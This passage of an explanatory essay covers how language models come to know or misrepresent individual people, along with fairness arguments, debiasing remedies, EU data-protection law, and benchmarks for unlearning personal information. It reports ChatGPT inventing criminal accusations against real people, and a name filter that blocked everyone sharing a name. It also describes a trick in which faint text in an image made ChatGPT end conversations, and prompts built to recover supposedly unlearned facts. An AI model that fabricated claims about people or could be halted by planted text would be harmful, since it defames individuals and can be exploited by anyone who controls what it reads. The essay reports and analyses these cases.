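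This shows that the names models favour can end up in large amounts of new text, but not that the new text makes later models favour them more. Newer versions of Claude used the name Elena Vasquez less often, but that doesn't settle the question, because most of the ResearchGate pages probably appeared too late to affect those versions. None of these studies examines both steps of the loop for real people.

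Web search could make the loop much faster, because a model can find a new page as soon as a search engine lists it, without retraining. An estate agent named in an AI-written list of recommendations could appear in a model's answer the same week.

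## Whether unequal knowledge of people is unfair, and the remedies

If a chatbot recommends one estate agent over another who is equally good, the first may gain a client, and the second never learns that anyone asked. Whether that is unfair to the second agent depends on why the model had information about only the first. People also disagree about whether it is wrong to judge a stranger by their name, and about how much control people should have over what a model associates with their own names.

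### Being known

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "Matthew effect" to the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Language models could strengthen this effect, because people now ask them to suggest experts, speakers and supervisors. American reporters name scientists with Chinese and African names less often than those with British names, so a model trained on their stories has less text that connects scientists with Chinese and African names to their discoveries. The model can pass on this disadvantage even if nobody at the company that built it is prejudiced.

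Unequal recognition isn't unfair in itself. Nobody wrongs an ordinary physicist by writing more about Nobel laureates. The complaint is stronger when two people have done equally notable work and a model knows one of them less well for an irrelevant reason. For groups A and B, and a measure of achievement x,

> unexplained gap = P(recognised | x, A) − P(recognised | x, B)

It is hard to choose which characteristics to hold equal when comparing groups. Suppose a model recognises 58% of male professors and 50% of female ones, but the gap falls to 2 points among professors with equal numbers of citations. The developer can say that the model added only 2 points. A critic can reply that women may get fewer citations for equally good work, in which case the other 6 points are partly an older injustice that the model has passed on. The 2-point gap is relevant to how much the developer is to blame,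 while the full 8-point gap is relevant to how much worse off the women are.

Defenders of the models can argue that a model should reflect what people have written. If newspapers covered one politician ten times as much as another, a model that treated the two as equally prominent would misrepresent that coverage. To correct the imbalance, a handful of companies would also have to decide, for more than a billion users, who deserves more attention.

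This defence is good when the question is about the record, as when a historian asks which scientists the press of the 1950s considered great. It is weaker when someone asks for the best tax lawyer in Leeds, because how often people have written about a lawyer may be a poor guide to how good that lawyer is.

Obscurity also has value. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists, even though courthouses and police stations held much of the same information in public files. The justices reasoned that gathering scattered records into one place threatens privacy in a way that the separate records don't. A model that could describe every private citizen would gather scattered information in the same way.

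The two interests conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different facts. A scientist can want models to know about her papers but not her address. Staufer and Morehouse asked 155 EU residents to rate how sensitive different kinds of information are, from 1 to 10. Financial information averaged 9.4 and location 8.2, but professional details averaged only 4.8.

Web search is the quickest way to make up for what a language model doesn't know about a person. If a dentist corrects her website, a chatbot that searches the web can use the correction in its next answer about her. But search helps most when the user already knows the person's name. When a user asks for recommendations, the search engine's ranking determines whose pages the model reads, and adding search made two Gemini models' lists of physicists less diverse. Search also makes people less obscure, since a chatbot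 can collect in seconds information that would take a neighbour an afternoon to find.

Broader training data could include local newspapers, digitised journals and more text in languages other than English. If the experiments with invented biographies are a guide, the new text would have to be varied, because extra copies of one article may teach a model little.

But broad collections also pick up information that nobody meant to share. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers in it, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés. The collection's creators had supplied software to blur faces, but it missed faces in an estimated 100 million images or more.

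CommonPool comes from Common Crawl, a web archive that developers also use to train language models, so text collections probably have similar problems. A tool lets people search CommonPool and ask for removal. Hong and colleagues point out that this puts the burden on people who may not know they are in the collection. Many website owners began to restrict AI crawlers in 2023, too late to affect CommonPool, which was built from snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022.

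A narrower approach would add text that people publish about their work, such as papers, professional registers and staff pages. This would help the unknown tax lawyer without exposing her finances, but it would not help people whose work produces no such text.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a private club in Washington the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men at the club probably worked there, so the statistics may have supported her assumption that he did too.

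The philosopher Rima Basu has used this case to argue that the woman wronged Franklin by what she believed as well as by what she said. Basu observes that we care what other people think of us as well as how they treat us. A friend who learns that you assumed the worst of her may expect an apology even if you never acted on the thought. Basu concludes that we owe it to people to relate to them as individuals instead of predicting them as we would the weather, and that a belief can violate this duty even when it is probably true.

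A related idea, moral encroachment, is that the amount of evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake. One simple way to express it is to compare the cost of a false belief, F, with the cost of failing to hold a true one, W. Believing is then acceptable only if

> probability > F / (F + W)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the assumption that an American called Jackson is Black just passes, at 53%. If a false belief is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The Jackson assumption then fails, but the assumption that someone called Zhang is Asian still passes, at 98%. This version of moral encroachment rules out weak inferences from names and allows strong ones. Basu's argument counts against even some strong inferences, because high odds don't make it respectful to treat a person as a typical member of a group.

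David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that beliefs can wrong people at all. On their view, Franklin could complain about the order to fetch a coat and about the woman's carelessness, but not about the belief itself. Georgi Gardiner thinks ordinary standards of evidence already explain what is wrong with most such beliefs. The club's attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't, so the woman had overlooked evidence in front of her. That explains Franklin's case well, but it helps less with a bare name, where there may be no other evidence to overlook.

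Tamar Gendler points out that in a society where race and occupation are linked, somebody who refuses to use that link will make less accurate predictions. Basu and others who defend moral encroachment reply that suspending judgment doesn't reduce accuracy, but someone who has to act may not have that option.

These ideas are also hard to apply to software, because a language model may not have beliefs in the relevant sense, and it produces probabilities instead of firm opinions. Sarah Moss has extended moral encroachment to probabilities, arguing that we should often keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics. The company that deploys a program can wrong people even if the program itself can't.

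Rejecting a job applicant over a name is a wrongful act on every one of these views, so the dispute hardly matters in that case. It matters more when a model infers a user's race and the inference never affects an answer. Nothing needs fixing there if only acts can wrong people. But if inferences can too, a developer has a reason to prevent the inference itself, which only some of the available remedies do.

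### Hiding, swapping or ignoring names

Hiding a name prevents the inference only if nothing else on the page supports it. A résumé may still mention a women's college or fluent Urdu. Redaction software also misses some names, and hiding names makes some tasks impossible, such as checking a nurse's licence or crediting an author.

Hiding names can even harm the people it is meant to help. In a French experiment that Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon published in 2015, the public employment service sent some firms anonymous résumés. Minority applicants did worse relative to others at these firms than at firms that saw names. The firms had volunteered, so they may have been unusually keen to interview minority applicants. Without names, they could no longer make allowances for gaps in those applicants' careers. Hiding names from language models could have the same effect,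 since some models slightly favour Black or female names in hiring.

Training on swapped names, which Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed, leaves names in the text but aims to stop them from affecting the model's output. The developer changes the names in training examples but not the correct answers. In 2019 Rowan Hall Maudslay and colleagues improved on random swaps by pairing male and female names that were about equally common and equally specific to one gender, which avoids replacing a common name with one that is rare in the training data. They tested this on word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

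Swapping names throughout a model's training text would also corrupt its facts. If "Robert" replaces "Hillary" in an article about the 2016 election, the model learns something false. The developer could leave famous people's names unchanged, but those names are the most likely to cause grounding. Swapping therefore suits the later stages of training, on tasks where the name should make no difference. Even then, some differences may remain, as they did after An and Rudinger's balanced training of BERT.

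The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the name. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found that adding statements to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced the gaps in Claude 2's decisions about hypothetical people. Such instructions failed with Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring prompts. They had more success when they found the directions in a model's internal numbers that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model can't use it.

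All of these remedies can fail when culture or gender is relevant to the request. Polish past-tense verbs show the subject's gender, so a translator given a placeholder instead of "Maria" has to guess. Someone called Priya Raman who asks for wedding readings may welcome a Tamil poem, or she may have grown up in Leeds and find the suggestion tiresome. Siddhesh Pawar and colleagues reported in 2025 that when users ask for suggestions, models often make strong cultural assumptions based on their names.

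A model can usually avoid both mistakes by offering a range of readings or asking what she would like, which takes one more message. In hiring, by contrast, the name has no legitimate use, and the software can discard it before the model starts. Developers therefore have good reason to choose a remedy for each task rather than apply one rule to every use of a name.

### Who wants control, and what the law promises

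In their audit of GPT-4o, Staufer and Morehouse asked 303 participants in 19 EU countries whether they would want popular models to erase or correct any personal data the models generate about them. After reading a short explanation of the right to be forgotten, 72% said yes. Some said their data belonged to them, and others worried about misuse or mistakes.

The participants weren't a representative sample. Their average age was 33, and 62% were men. They had also just seen what GPT-4o produced about them, and 59% said they wouldn't be upset if a model generated personal data about them, whether right or wrong. The question about control mentioned no drawbacks, such as losing accurate information about their work. The 72% is therefore good evidence that these people wanted the option of control, but not that they would use it.

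EU residents already have some of these rights on paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including public information. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. Article 15 lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them and where it came from, and Article 16 lets them have errors corrected. Article 17, the right to be forgotten, lets them have data erased in some circumstances, such as when the organisation processed it unlawfully. This right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

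Search engines comply with erasure requests by delisting, which means they stop showing a page in the results for a person's name, though the page stays online. A language model has no list of pages from which to remove one. Deleting a chatbot's saved "memories" of a user doesn't remove what the model learned about that person in training either, because the memories are separate from the weights.

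### Do the weights contain personal data?

People may have a right to have a model's weights changed if the weights contain personal data. Otherwise, they can demand only that the chatbot stop producing the offending answers.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model's weights contain no personal data. A model has tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and numbers that describe how tokens tend to follow one another, but no entry for a woman called Mia Müller. A token such as "ller" doesn't identify anybody, unlike a library card number, which is personal data because its purpose is to identify one cardholder. The paper accepts that researchers have extracted training text from some models, but argues that such attacks usually take expertise and a lot of effort and may be illegal.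 Under EU law, only lawful means of identification that don't take disproportionate effort count. Denmark's data protection authority had also concluded in 2023 that a model contains no personal data.

The argument from tokens is weak. A text file also stores "Mia Müller" as separate characters, yet it contains personal data because software can reassemble them. Yona and colleagues linked a neuron to Barack Obama, which suggests that some weights hold information about one person. And users can get a celebrity's birthday from a chatbot without attacking it.

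The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their data from the model or that a query could produce it, whether or not the user intended that. National authorities have to decide this case by case.

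Any general chatbot that can state facts about living celebrities seems to fail that test. But the opinion leaves authorities a lot of freedom. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in it and expected different authorities to reach different conclusions. The position of Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), seems closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's. It opened a consultation by stating that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

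The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between the two. It compares the prompt to a key and asks whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key in a given application. On this view, the same weights could contain personal data when they run a public chatbot and none when they run a tool that only sorts invoices. This fits the evidence about recognition, because a model can hold detailed facts about a senator but only a guess about her neighbour. However, this view also means the legal status of the weights can change when a company finds a new use for them.

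A false statement about a person may have no source in the training data, which raises the question of whether it is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen argues that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. On this view, a short story in which a real person robs a bank would differ from an answer that reports the robbery as fact.

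Staufer and Morehouse propose that anything a model consistently associates with a person across many queries should count as personal data, whether or not it is true. People would have limited rights to have these associations corrected or erased, but no such rights over inconsistent guesses. Companies would not have to correct random noise, but one false accusation of murder can do serious harm even if the model never repeats it.

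### The complaints against OpenAI

The privacy group noyb, based in Vienna, has brought two complaints that test these duties. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as the group's founder, Max Schrems. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about him. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to disclose what data it had about him or where the data came from.

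The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened, but other details in the answer resembled his real life. noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority that the answer violated the duty of accuracy. noyb wants OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model so that it stops making such errors.

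ChatGPT has since gained web search and stopped repeating the story. But noyb argues that the false information may still be in the system, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). If the model invented the murders from nothing, there may be no stored falsehood to delete, only a tendency to make things up about people it has little information about.

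Neither complaint has led to a decision. OpenAI has its European headquarters in Ireland, so both cases went to the Irish Data Protection Commission. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the first had reached the commission's complaint-handling unit by January 2025, and noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in late October 2026. The commission had taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025, and noyb listed it as pending in late November 2026.

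Italy's data protection authority acted faster, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. But a court in Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

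The rules may change. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed their position on a package of amendments, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that their position would keep the definition of personal data. But it would add an article that lets companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without consent. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies that find sensitive data, such as health records, in their training data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs.

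noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' profits would normally outweigh people's rights. It also says that the safeguards in the text, including the right to object, would apply anyway. KIberblick reads the text less severely, since companies would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people concerned, and many already rely on legitimate interest. The proposal isn't law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the final text could be different.

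### The names that ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Some suspected that a member of the Rothschild family, David Mayer de Rothschild, had asked for the block. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon let ChatGPT write it again.

Users found that several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The reason may be that some of these people had complained about false statements ChatGPT made about them. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Turley, an American law professor, complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment allegation against him.

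A filter of this kind compares the letters in an answer with a list. It can't tell which David Faber the answer is about, so it blocks all of them, including one on a class list that a teacher wants to put in alphabetical order. The cost to others depends on the share of mentions. If s is the requester's share of all mentions of the full name, then

> fraction of blocked mentions that concern somebody else = 1 − s

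Filtering a unique name blocks nothing about other people. But if the requester accounts for 5% of the mentions of a common name, 95% of what the filter blocks is about other people, who didn't ask for it. Blocking also removes true and favourable information about the requester, as Schrems learned from OpenAI's reply.

The block also created a security problem. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that faint text reading "David Mayer" in an image could make ChatGPT end a conversation. Anyone who didn't want chatbots to read a web page could have put a blocked name on it.

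One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, had already had years of trouble with travel and post because of American security checks against a list of names. A wanted Chechen militant had used his name as an alias. Adding a date of birth or an employer to the filter would help to separate people who share a name, but the software would then have to work out from the conversation which one the user meant.

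### Removing a person from a model

Unlearning means removing specific information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the model then behaves as if its training text had never mentioned a given person. Researchers can rarely check this for a real person, because they would have to train a second large model on text that leaves that person out.

Pratyush Maini and colleagues got around the problem in 2024 with a test called TOFU. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained models on all of them. They asked unlearning methods to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and trained reference models that had never seen those authors. For each question, they compared how probable the model found wrong answers and a reworded correct one, after adjusting for length:

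> truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the correct answer

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and the wrong ones an average of 0.02. The ratio is 0.1, so the information is still in the model. After successful unlearning, the ratios should look like those of the reference model. They shouldn't be much higher, because avoiding the correct answer unusually strongly also reveals that the information is still there. A statistical test compares the two sets of ratios, and further questions check whether the model has retained information about the other authors, real writers and the world. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried convincingly removed the information about the authors without substantial damage elsewhere.

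Zhuoran Jin and colleagues tested methods for removing a language model's knowledge of 200 famous real people in a 2024 benchmark called RWKU. They couldn't train reference models, so they tried to recover the removed facts with fill-in-the-blank prompts, direct questions and prompts designed to trick the model. They also asked about closely related people and subjects, because removing a model's knowledge of a singer shouldn't remove its knowledge of the rest of the band.

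A model can seem to have forgotten information that is still recoverable. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve models' other abilities and found that the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, as people commonly do to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding erased many of the changes.

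Frequently mentioned people seem to be harder to remove from a model. TOFU can't show this, because each of its fictional authors has the same number of questions. In 2025, Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach found that facts were harder to unlearn when they appeared more often in a model's original training text. They also found that tests based on probabilities could disagree with tests based on what the model writes, and that the disagreement grew with the size of the model. They studied facts rather than whole people, but many facts about a famous person appear frequently in training text. Perhaps a model trained on many wordings of a fact can retrieve it in many ways, so that blocking one leaves others open.

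The people who are hardest to remove from a model, such as politicians, often have the weakest claim to removal, because the public has a legitimate interest in what they do. Someone mentioned three times in the training data has a stronger claim and should be easier to remove, but it is harder to show that the removal worked, because the model may never have produced the facts about her reliably. If she has a common name, the change could also affect the model's information about other people with that name.

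Unlearning does not prevent errors like the one that harmed Holmen, because no document said that he had killed his sons. It could make such errors more likely if it removed the facts about a person but left the name familiar, since models tend to invent details in that situation. Training a model to decline when it lacks facts about a person would protect Holmen better. Unlike a filter, it could also let the model answer questions about a namesake it has facts about.
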